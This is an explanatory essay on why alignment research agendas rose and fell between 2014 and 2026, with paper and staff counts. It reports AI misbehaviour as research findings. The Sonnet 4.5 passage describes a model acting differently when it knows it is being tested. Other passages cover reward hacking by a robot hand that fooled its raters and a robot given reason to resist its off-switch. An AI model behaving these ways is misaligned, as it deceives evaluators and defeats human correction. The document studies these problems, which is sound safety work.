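# Why interest in AI alignment research agendas shifts over time

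## What a research agenda is and what makes one rise or fall

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody checked beforehand. The field took shape in the 2010s among a small group of people worried about future systems far more capable than those of the time. Researchers have pursued several competing programmes at once, and the favoured one has changed every few years. In the mid-2010s, the leading programme was a mathematical theory of rational agents. Attention later moved to ways for people to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check, then to studying how neural networks compute internally, and since 2025 to a wider mix of programmes.

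The competition exists partly because the word "alignment" covers more than one aim. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate three in *Position*. Task Reliability means that a system competently does what its developers want. Social Judiciousness means that a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends. Takeover Avoidance concerns highly capable future systems that might work towards outcomes people do not want and resist any attempt to stop them, a worry that goes back at least to Alan Turing in 1951. These aims can conflict. Someone who studies misinformation has good reason to want language models that state fewer falsehoods, but someone who fears takeover may object that a more competent model, without added safeguards, is also better able to scheme. *Position* traces the phrase "AI alignment" to research on takeover around 2016, with related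 uses from 2014, and the people who founded the main agendas were mostly concerned with takeover.

Even researchers who share an aim disagree about methods, and they have trouble settling their disagreements by experiment. In most sciences, when two theories predict different outcomes, researchers run an experiment. But alignment researchers disagree largely about systems more capable than any that exist, such as whether a supervision scheme would work on a machine smarter than its supervisors. They can test the scheme on current models, but then they have to argue about how far the results apply to more capable ones. The most optimistic researchers think a method that aligns today's models will probably align their successors. The most pessimistic think success with a weaker system is no evidence about a stronger one, because a capable system with bad goals would have a reason to behave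 well until it no longer needed to. Most researchers' views are somewhere in between, and are closely related to which experiments they find persuasive.

### Agendas and their theories of change

A research agenda is a line of alignment work with a shared problem, shared methods and a stated reason why success would make AI safer. That reason, written out as a chain of steps from the research to safer AI, is the agenda's theory of change. The 2025 edition of Arb Research's yearly survey of technical AI safety lists dozens of agendas and gives most of them a theory of change in a line or two.

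Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what an ideal agent is and how its goals could be specified. Its supporters hope to learn what any aligned agent must be like, then design systems that stay aligned even when they reflect on and modify themselves. Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot check directly. One such method, debate, trains two AI systems to argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that true claims are ultimately easier to defend than false ones. Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Its supporters argue that someone with a model's full "circuit diagram" could predict what the model would do in a new situation and check its goals for signs of trouble.

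Several agendas often address the same problem. The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 24 agendas under the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and six under the problem that an agent with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. A researcher can therefore abandon one agenda and still work on the same problem.

A theory of change also rests on assumptions, which can prove false even when the research goes well. One example is what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, the routine work of nudging a model towards better behaviour by training on its outputs. The survey's theory of change for this work consists mostly of assumptions: that progress is smooth, that deception is hard for models that haven't practised it, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. If deception turned out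 to be easy, the case for this agenda would weaken even if its methods improved on every benchmark.

### Proxy tasks and baselines

Since nobody can run the final test, researchers need proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the safety goal they care about. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gives an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that announced its change of direction. The team's theory of change starts from the need to evaluate how aligned future models are. The team then derives a narrower goal, to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested. The proxy task is to find a current model that does this and see whether the behavior can be suppressed.

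Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, was such a model. Its rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become good at recognising a test and choosing the most ethical action. Researchers at Anthropic then used steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text). When they subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the suppression was only partial, or lower, because steering can itself cause bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team regards telling behaviour that steering reveals from behaviour that it causes as a core difficulty of the task.

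A baseline is the simplest competing method, which a new method must beat to show that it is useful. The team advises starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing something new only once these have failed. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method Anthropic's researchers used was to derive the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and far more elaborate tools did no better.

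Proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss any model that deceived people strategically. Google DeepMind's researchers propose checking for this by asking whether success on the task would really make one believe that the larger goal was closer. Jha and his co-authors similarly ask researchers to distinguish, in published papers, between alignment as an ideal and the "alignment proxies" in their experiments.

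Some researchers reject this way of choosing work. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asks the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had the theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should lean towards it. If an agenda has had no success on any task after several years, it has probably earned its loss of support by the DeepMind team's standard, but by Ngo's it may just be early.

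### The main shifts, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, were working on agent foundations, an agenda for aligning highly advanced systems. Between 2016 and 2018 attention turned to training methods. Paul Christiano developed amplification, in which a person delegates subquestions to copies of a model and the model then learns to imitate the result, and in 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate. Mechanistic interpretability developed alongside these methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists its main steps: pictures of what image networks respond to in 2017, the "Circuits" programme of reverse engineering in 2020, work on mechanisms inside language models by 2022, and sparse autoencoders applied to very large models by mid-2024. Sparse autoencoders are small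 networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few recognisable features. Also in 2024, according to the wiki *Technical AI Safety Research*, a second-hand source, MIRI concluded that alignment research was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" unless governments slowed AI development. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was moving away from complete reverse engineering. By the last weeks of 2026 interpretability alone had divided into six orientations, according to Barez and colleagues, ranging from the old ambition of complete mechanistic understanding to having models interpret themselves.

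### Three meanings of "interest"

Interest in an agenda can mean the number of people and papers devoted to it, its share of the field, or how highly other researchers regard it. These can move in opposite directions.

When a field is growing, a research agenda's share of papers can fall even as its number of papers rises. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the papers at ten large conferences, and found that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Judging by the totals, the number of these interpretability papers rose about twentyfold over the same years, from a very small base. The fall in share did not require anyone to leave interpretability. After companies released chat models, many researchers took up red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and safety training for those models.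 Agent foundations lost nearly all of its share, although it continued to produce a handful of conference papers.

Esteem is harder to measure, because the evidence for it is mostly what people say. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called mechanistic interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". In 2025 Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders and the leader of the DeepMind team. Wiblin said in his introduction that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda now considered its most ambitious vision probably dead. Headcount was therefore rising while Nanda lost faith in the field's original goal. These are the judgements of two people, and Nanda's applies only to the most ambitious version of the agenda, since he continued to work on interpretability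 with more modest aims. Esteem probably often changes before the other two. A student who picks a topic when its reputation is highest will publish a year or more later, when that reputation may have fallen.

### Rival explanations of a shift

The explanation that reflects best on a field is that its members tried a method, saw it do worse than they had hoped or worse than a baseline, and moved on. The DeepMind team says it changed direction partly because it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, both in its own work and in other people's.

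Interest can also shift because something new became possible, even if nobody learned that the old agenda was bad. The same team points out that recent models show behaviours, such as awareness of being tested and hints of scheming, that nobody could study in earlier models because those models did not show them. Researchers have also become better at deliberately training a chosen bad behaviour into a model, so they know the right answer when they test a method for detecting it. New models can also create demand for research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) attributes the growth of mechanistic interpretability to the spread of large language models into medicine, legal reasoning and national security, where people need to know why a model produced a given output. This is plausible, but the number of papers would rise in much the same way if the cause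 were fashion.

The next explanation is roughly fashion, meaning that newcomers and money go to the topics that are most visible. When a field multiplies in size within a few years, most of its members have chosen their topic recently, and they choose among the topics they have heard of and can get funding for. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, commented under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the alignment community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", meaning its regard for Chris Olah, the best-known pioneer of interpretability. Hendrycks had been a sceptic for years and left interpretability out of his own list of open problems in 2021, so he is hardly neutral, but he held his doubts before they were common. Ngo, in his comment, suspects that the growing influence of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good)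 turned his generation of researchers away from aiming at scientific breakthroughs. He expects the full story to be more complicated, and neither he nor Hendrycks offers data.

The last explanation is selection, which can shift a field's interests without anyone changing their mind. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. If some researchers choose tractable problems and others choose the problems they consider most important, the first group will publish, find jobs and train students, while the second will often have little to show and will drift away. After some years, most of the field will be working on tractable problems. This selection also distorts the record. Arb Research concedes that its survey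 mostly captures work that could already be written up as a paper, so an agenda whose members publish little will look smaller in it than it is.

One shift can have several of these causes at once, and they can be hard to separate. The DeepMind team cites both disappointing results and more capable models, and the two are connected, because some of the tests that disappointed the team needed a model with behaviour worth testing. The causes of agent foundations' decline are even less clear. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* recalls that MIRI had both articulated and promoted the agenda, and that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. They were responding to one organisation's opinion of its prospects, although this looks like learning from results. MIRI's stated conclusion was that it did not expect the research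 to succeed soon enough, which is compatible with the mathematics being sound and with the agenda being worth pursuing for anyone who expects to have more years.

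## How much each agenda has grown or shrunk, in numbers

Interpretability's share of safety papers has fallen, which can happen even when the number of interpretability papers grows. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in one year, 56 of them on interpretability, and 1,000 papers some years later, 330 of them on interpretability. The number of interpretability papers has risen almost sixfold, but their share has dropped from 56% to 33% because papers on everything else rose from 44 to 670. The new share is the old share times the agenda's growth factor, divided by the field's growth factor, or 56% × 5.9 ÷ 10 ≈ 33%.

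The real figures are much like those in this invented case. They come from separate counts of conference papers, posts and preprints, and staff, and each count leaves out a good part of the work.

### Conference papers

Silva's count of papers by agenda is the most detailed, covering 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted to their main tracks between 2020 and 2025. Four are general machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three deal with language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three with the ethics of AI (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva used a language model to sort the papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A later version of the model was then used to recheck the safety and ethics papers, drop those in which safety or ethics was only a minor concern, and assign each of the others a main topic.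 This left 2,182 safety papers, including 34 from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025.

Silva gives the agendas' shares by year. Multiplying them by the yearly totals gives approximate numbers of papers:

| Topic group | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting and understanding models | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) | about 22-fold |
| Attacking, constraining and evaluating models | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) | about 130-fold |
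| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) | about 1.3-fold |
| Everything else, including scalable oversight | 3 (9%) | about 90 (7%) | about 30-fold |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | about 38-fold |

Agent foundations stayed about the same size while the field grew 38-fold. The figures start too late to show its decline, because attention had turned to training methods before 2020.

The 2020 shares are unreliable because they are based on only 34 papers. Reclassifying three papers would move a share by nearly nine percentage points in 2020, but by only about 0.2 points in 2025. If we treat the 34 papers as a sample, a standard 95% interval for interpretability's share in 2020 runs from about 39% to 71%. The lower end is still above the 2025 figure, so the fall is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Silva marks the shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 safety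 papers.

To check the classifier, Silva had a model from a different company label samples of the same papers. The two models agreed on the topic group 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.83. The models also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the study, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the study's authors reviewed the 34 disagreements on that question and agreed with the main model in 29 of them. The total number of safety papers is therefore less certain than how they divide into topics.

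The definition of safety is a larger source of uncertainty. Silva's definition is narrow and covers only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition. Silva's first screening classified only 27% of their safety papers as safety, and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning. Counting robustness and uncertainty estimation as safety would make the field much bigger and would probably change interpretability's share of it.

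The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, and important work in this field often appears as a post. For instance, the totals would not include the announcement in which Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse engineering, because it was not a conference paper.

### Mechanistic interpretability on its own

Silva's interpretability papers cover more than mechanistic interpretability. The rules include any work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models. They exclude explanations written for the people a system affects, which count as ethics, and after-the-fact explanations of narrow models, which count as reliability.

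*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts mechanistic interpretability separately, in a corpus of 80,814 main-track papers from ACL, CVPR (a computer-vision conference), ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2017 to 2025. The label "mechanistic interpretability" applied to 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, spread over three of the five conferences. The count rose 3.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. The label's share of all papers in the corpus rose from about 0.11% in 2023 to about 0.51% in 2025.

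Silva's total for all safety papers grew only about 2.2-fold between 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the corpora differ, but it suggests that mechanistic interpretability gained share within safety research in 2025, even though interpretability as a whole had a much smaller share than in 2020.

The method probably undercounts papers, because a program extracted key phrases from titles and authors' keywords, then merged variants of the same term. It could easily miss a paper that traced a circuit through a language model but never used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Some of the growth may also come from researchers adopting the phrase for work they had been doing under another name. The broader label "interpretability" also grew, peaking at 4.4 times its 2022 level.

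The same study projects 300 to 500 mechanistic interpretability papers a year by 2027, based on a publication pattern that tends to come before a surge. When the researchers defined the pattern using only data up to 2021 and tested it on later years, only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge. That is twice the base rate, but still too low to rely on for any one topic.

### Posts and preprints

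Arb Research's yearly survey is the best source for work that never reaches a conference. The 2025 edition covers December 2024 to November 2025 and lists "some outputs" under each agenda, meaning papers, posts and other public work. A selection:

| Area | Agenda | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders | 44 |
| | Reverse engineering | 33 |
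| | Activation engineering, which includes steering | 15 |
| | Lie and deception detectors | 11 |
| | Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |
| Evaluation | Red-teaming | 57 |
| | Capability evaluations | 34 |
| Watching and containing models | Control: getting useful work from models that may be working against their overseers | 22 |
| | Chain-of-thought monitoring: reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble | 17 |
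| Model behaviour | Emergent misalignment: narrow bad training that makes a model misbehave broadly | 17 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate | 6 |
| | Weak-to-strong generalisation: weaker models supervising stronger ones | 4 |
| Theory | Agent foundations | 10 |
| | The learning-theoretic agenda: a mathematical theory of agents and of their alignment with people | 6 |

Across all entries, interpretability has about 200 of roughly 825 outputs, or about a quarter, and evaluations have about 180. The theory entries together have 65, around 8%, a far larger share than agent foundations has at conferences. The gap is wider for control, which has 22 outputs here in a single year, whereas Silva found two conference papers with control as their main topic in six years. Silva allowed each paper one main topic, so some control work may be counted under safeguards or monitoring, but that probably doesn't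 explain the whole difference.

Sparse coding has more entries than any other interpretability agenda in the year that ended with Google DeepMind's team switching to pragmatic interpretability. Pragmatic interpretability has three entries, which is what one would expect if researchers' output on an agenda lags behind their opinion of it.

The survey's *Methodology* page explains why these numbers are only a rough guide. The compilers searched preprints for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", followed about 120 safety researchers, and went through every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. This produced more than 3,000 candidate links. A language model filtered them before people reviewed the rest by hand, and the compilers found that the automated steps systematically missed things. They spent about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists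 in most of the subjects. One output can also appear under several agendas, so the totals above contain some double counting.

A reader from AE Studio pointed out that the three outputs listed in the company's survey entry had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, at an address containing placeholder text. The reader suspected a language model. Someone asked separately how much AI had helped with the post, and the compilers answered that they had written the review themselves. They pointed to a note saying they had used language models for tasks including extracting details from links and final formatting. The entry's count of three still holds because the links were real, but neither the compilers nor the specialists who checked the draft caught the errors. It is unclear how many other entries have the same problem.

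### Comparing editions of the survey

The number of links in the survey is a poor measure of the field's growth. The survey had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers put the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360 in 2025. They also say they "looked harder" in 2025, and on these figures that explains most of that year's increase.

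The categories changed too. Earlier editions named many agendas after a person or organisation, while the 2025 edition mostly sorts them by type of solution. Readers can follow only a few headings across all three years.

The 2023 edition had an interpretability entry for complete, bottom-up reconstruction of a model's algorithms, but none for sparse autoencoders. The 2024 edition had entries for "good-enough" mechanistic interpretability and for sparse autoencoders, and the 2025 edition had more than a dozen entries on interpretability. Many more people seem to have joined mechanistic interpretability after Gavin, who co-wrote the 2023 edition, judged with low confidence that it "probably has its share of people by now".

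Scalable oversight seems to have shrunk. Gavin's impression in 2023 was that the big laboratories were "betting the farm" on it. The 2024 edition had a heading for task decomposition, the idea behind amplification, but the 2025 edition's list of active agendas does not. The whole section on getting AI systems to help with alignment, which includes debate, has about 25 outputs. This count may understate the work, since laboratories can use such methods in training without publishing.

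The survey moved evaluations from a heading in its section on understanding models to a section of their own. Its compilers say they did this because the subject had become so large.

### People

AI safety organisations had about 300 full-time equivalents doing technical work in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from staff estimates for some 70 organisations. Ten of these work mainly on interpretability and have about 122 staff, a fifth of the total. Six of the ten were founded in 2024 and have nearly half of the interpretability staff. Agent foundations has eight people at three small groups, excluding the ten at MIRI, who no longer count as technical researchers.

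These categories are crude because each organisation gets only one. All 40 people counted at Anthropic go under interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. All 30 at Google DeepMind go under miscellaneous work, although its interpretability team is one of the best known in the field.

The estimates are too low in some places and too high in others. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley ten staff, but someone who works there said it has about 18 technical staff. The same person noted that many Chinese groups were missing. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

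A bigger omission is people who work on safety without calling it that. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone, mostly at AI companies. If that is roughly right, a total of 600 for the whole field covers only self-described safety organisations and misses much of the work on making models behave as intended.

The headcount doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers Silva counted rose at least tenfold. Most of the new papers probably came from university and industry researchers whom the headcount doesn't include, though safety organisations may also have become more productive.

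### Why interpretability can still seem to dominate

Interpretability accounts for about a third of Silva's safety papers in 2025, a quarter of the outputs in Arb Research's survey and a fifth of the staff. It is a minority by all three measures, though people in the field often talk as if it had taken over.

Interpretability remains the largest single topic. Over the six years, Silva found 761 papers on it, against 422 on red-teaming and 398 on alignment training. A newcomer can therefore meet it more often than any other topic, even though it makes up well under half the total.

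Observers also differ in what they count as the field. Many of the researchers behind the boom in red-teaming and safety training work on the models companies sell today. Someone who worries mainly about takeover by future systems may not consider this alignment research. Excluding red-teaming, adversarial robustness and alignment training from Silva's six-year total raises interpretability's share to about 62%. So an observer who says interpretability dominates and a bibliometrician who reports that its share has fallen can both be right.

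The growth in the number of people also matters. A researcher keeping up with every interpretability paper from these conferences had about 19 to read in 2020 and over 400 by 2025. To people who work on interpretability, this feels like the subject is taking over, whatever is happening in the rest of the field.

### What experts say should come next

Counts of papers and staff show where effort has gone. One source on where researchers think more effort should go is a pair of conferences in Singapore, each of which produced an agreed list of priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the first, in April 2025. Its report, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It lists mechanistic interpretability as an example of how to verify that a system meets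 its specification. It places scalable oversight in the area of controlling very advanced systems, alongside weak-to-strong generalisation and the theory of advanced agents.

In May 2026 a second meeting, with participants from 13 countries, revised the list. The biggest change was to make societal resilience a fourth main area; in 2025 it had been the last part of the area on control. Societal resilience means preparing for failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. The participants cited growing misuse and malfunction as the reason for the change. They also singled out openly released models whose safeguards users can remove, and models that recognise tests or undermine oversight. A companion report was entirely about managing the risks of AI agents.

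Interpretability isn't among the headline priorities for 2026, but it wasn't one of the three main areas in 2025 either, so its absence is weak evidence that it is less valued now. The lists also come from a process designed to find broad agreement among companies, governments and academics, which favours problems they all already recognise. An agenda with a few committed supporters and many doubters would have trouble getting on such a list, however promising it was.

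## From theories of rational agents to training methods, 2014 to 2018

Agent foundations was the leading programme of the mid-2010s. MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set it out in a December 2014 technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify goals worth giving it, and how to make sure it cooperates when its designers correct their mistakes.

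They chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few other people were working on, and whose solutions would help with alignment in particular. They also looked for problems that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. For example, an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers would be a bad choice for the task of removing those reasons.

Soares and Fallenstein began their case for putting theory first with the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a genetic algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that modelled only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein expected a machine smarter than people to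 find many more such solutions, so they wanted designers to understand why a system would behave well in untested situations.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for computer chess in 1950. Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to build, but programmers can use the description to understand what their shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields practice had come before theory, and that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant.

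### Trusting a successor

One of the agenda's problems concerns an agent that builds a successor at least as capable as itself, perhaps by rewriting its own code. The agent cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because a successor that predictable would be no smarter than the agent. The agent therefore needs general reasons to trust the successor.

Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action is safe, and the successor would follow the same rule with the same axioms. The agent could show that the successor's actions will be safe by proving that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two share axioms, the agent would have to prove that everything its own axioms prove is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, closely related to Gödel's work on incompleteness, rules this out, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The theorem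 shows that if a system of this kind can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. An agent that accepted this rule for every X could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe.

The agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But the successor then has to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

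Soares and Fallenstein defended studying this problem in machines that reason by formal proof, though today's machines do not. They argued that engineers use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that much of the difficulty carries over to early probabilistic versions of logic. Abram Demski, who worked on the problem at MIRI for years, gives a broader reason to care about it in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He asks when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail, a question that also applies to people deciding whether to trust an AI.

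### What logical induction achieved

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, but a real reasoner can have a program's complete code and not know what the program will output. One problem in the 2014 agenda was how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Will Sawin and Demski had already proved that no computer program could even approximate one attractive answer.

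In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a way for a program to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. They imagined a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so the share's price acts as the statement's probability. They counted the prices as good reasoning if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, suppose that no fast method can predict a certain very distant digit of pi. The price of "this digit is 7" should then be about ten cents until someone works the digit out, because a trader could profit from a long run of such bets at any other price.

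Garrabrant's team built an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that its probabilities become consistent in the limit. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. It also leaves open how an agent should work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, another problem on the 2014 list. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the result "not a full answer" to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works, though he found it an interesting hint.

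### Robots that are unsure what people want

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began by asking what a robot could learn by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from around 2000, infers a person's reward function (a numerical score for what they want) from their behaviour, but does not specify what the robot should do with that information. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to make coffee for that person rather than to want coffee itself.

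In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot does well by learning what the person wants and helping to achieve it. They also showed that a person who does the task as well as possible may be a poor teacher, because the robot can learn more from a less efficient action.

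The same group applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*, also from 2016. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to press the switch. Let U be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of E[U], the average over the robot's beliefs. If the person always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. This is at least as high as the expected value of acting immediately or switching off.

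Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6. The robot therefore prefers to let the person control the switch, although nobody programmed it to obey.

But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better by waiting only if *e* is below 40%, which is also the robot's estimate of the chance that its action is bad. The robot therefore has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more confident. With these payoffs, a robot that is 99% sure that its action is good gains by waiting only if the person errs less than 1% of the time.

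Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the confidence might be misplaced. The argument requires the robot to have a sound model of the person and of what the person might want. If a programmer's error leaves the true reward function out of the possibilities the robot considers, the robot can become certain of something false and treat an order to shut down as the person's mistake. The robot may therefore ignore the switch when designers most need it, after they have made an error. Carey thought that obedience to shutdown commands should depend on much weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly. Soares and Fallenstein had similarly warned in 2014 that an agent uncertain about values could still resist changes to a flawed method of learning them.

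Carey's objection shows that uncertainty about rewards cannot be the only safeguard, because the designers have to specify correctly in advance what the robot can be uncertain about. Such uncertainty may still be useful.

### Alignment as machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, restated many of the same worries for people who train neural networks. It describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess to earn its reward for a tidy room. It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or wrongly apply habits learned in one building to another. The fifth problem is scalable oversight, which here means training a system well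 when people can check only a little of its work.

Several of these problems resemble ones in MIRI's agenda. Soares and Fallenstein had asked how to give an agent a reason to have little impact on the world, and had worried about agents that seize control of the observations used to score them. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues added suggestions for experiments. For example, a graduate student could build a small simulated world and test whether a new method led the agent to break fewer vases.

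MIRI was also moving in this direction. In July 2016 it retitled its 2014 agenda to distinguish it from a second one that it planned to pursue in parallel, according to an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The second agenda concerned advanced machine-learning systems. In it, Taylor et al. (2016) observed that naive attempts to specify a satisfactory objective usually produce functions that reward unintended behaviour.

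A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents without writing down the objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model gives each clip a score. If two clips score A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)), so a one-point lead means about 73%. The agent learns to earn a high score while people keep judging new clips. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

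The method also failed in ways that researchers could see and study. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera. The people judging the clips rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object. Christiano's work on amplification was partly an attempt to help people judge tasks that they could not assess by looking. Companies later trained their chat models with methods developed from this one.

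Experiments from these years gave people another way to work on alignment, though none of them refuted agent foundations. This kind of work produced results in weeks and didn't require the unusual mathematical tastes that MIRI looked for in its recruits.

### MIRI's own account

MIRI's reasons changed over time. In the 2018 statement, Soares defended research aimed at "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused him at age ten and had confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 until later mathematicians cleared up the confusion. He wanted similar progress on ideas such as "optimization" because he believed developers could build very powerful AI by trial and error without understanding such ideas.

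The statement also described projects that MIRI had begun in 2017 alongside agent foundations, including a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers a little at a time during training. MIRI hoped to find a method that was just as widely applicable but produced results that were easier to understand and align. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas and kept most of the details private.

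In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He was referring to the work begun in 2017, not to agent foundations, and the same update included praise for new work on agents by Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy. Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but he said the work was going too slowly given how soon very capable AI might arrive. Secrecy may have contributed. Demski later wrote that private research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and he thought this had slowed the work significantly.

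By January 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI had become less hopeful that technical solutions would arrive in time. It had become more hopeful that governments would act, because politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In June MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, increasingly doubted that the team's work would produce significant results soon enough.

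### Three reasons for the decline

Of the reasons for the shift, slow progress comes closest to being a research result. Soares said in 2018 that the original version of the problem of trust between an agent and its successors had been solved, but Demski still called such trust his main research programme in 2024. Logical induction was an advance, but nobody building AI systems could use it. This progress is disappointing after ten years, though a small group of mathematicians working on a new subject could reasonably expect to need longer.

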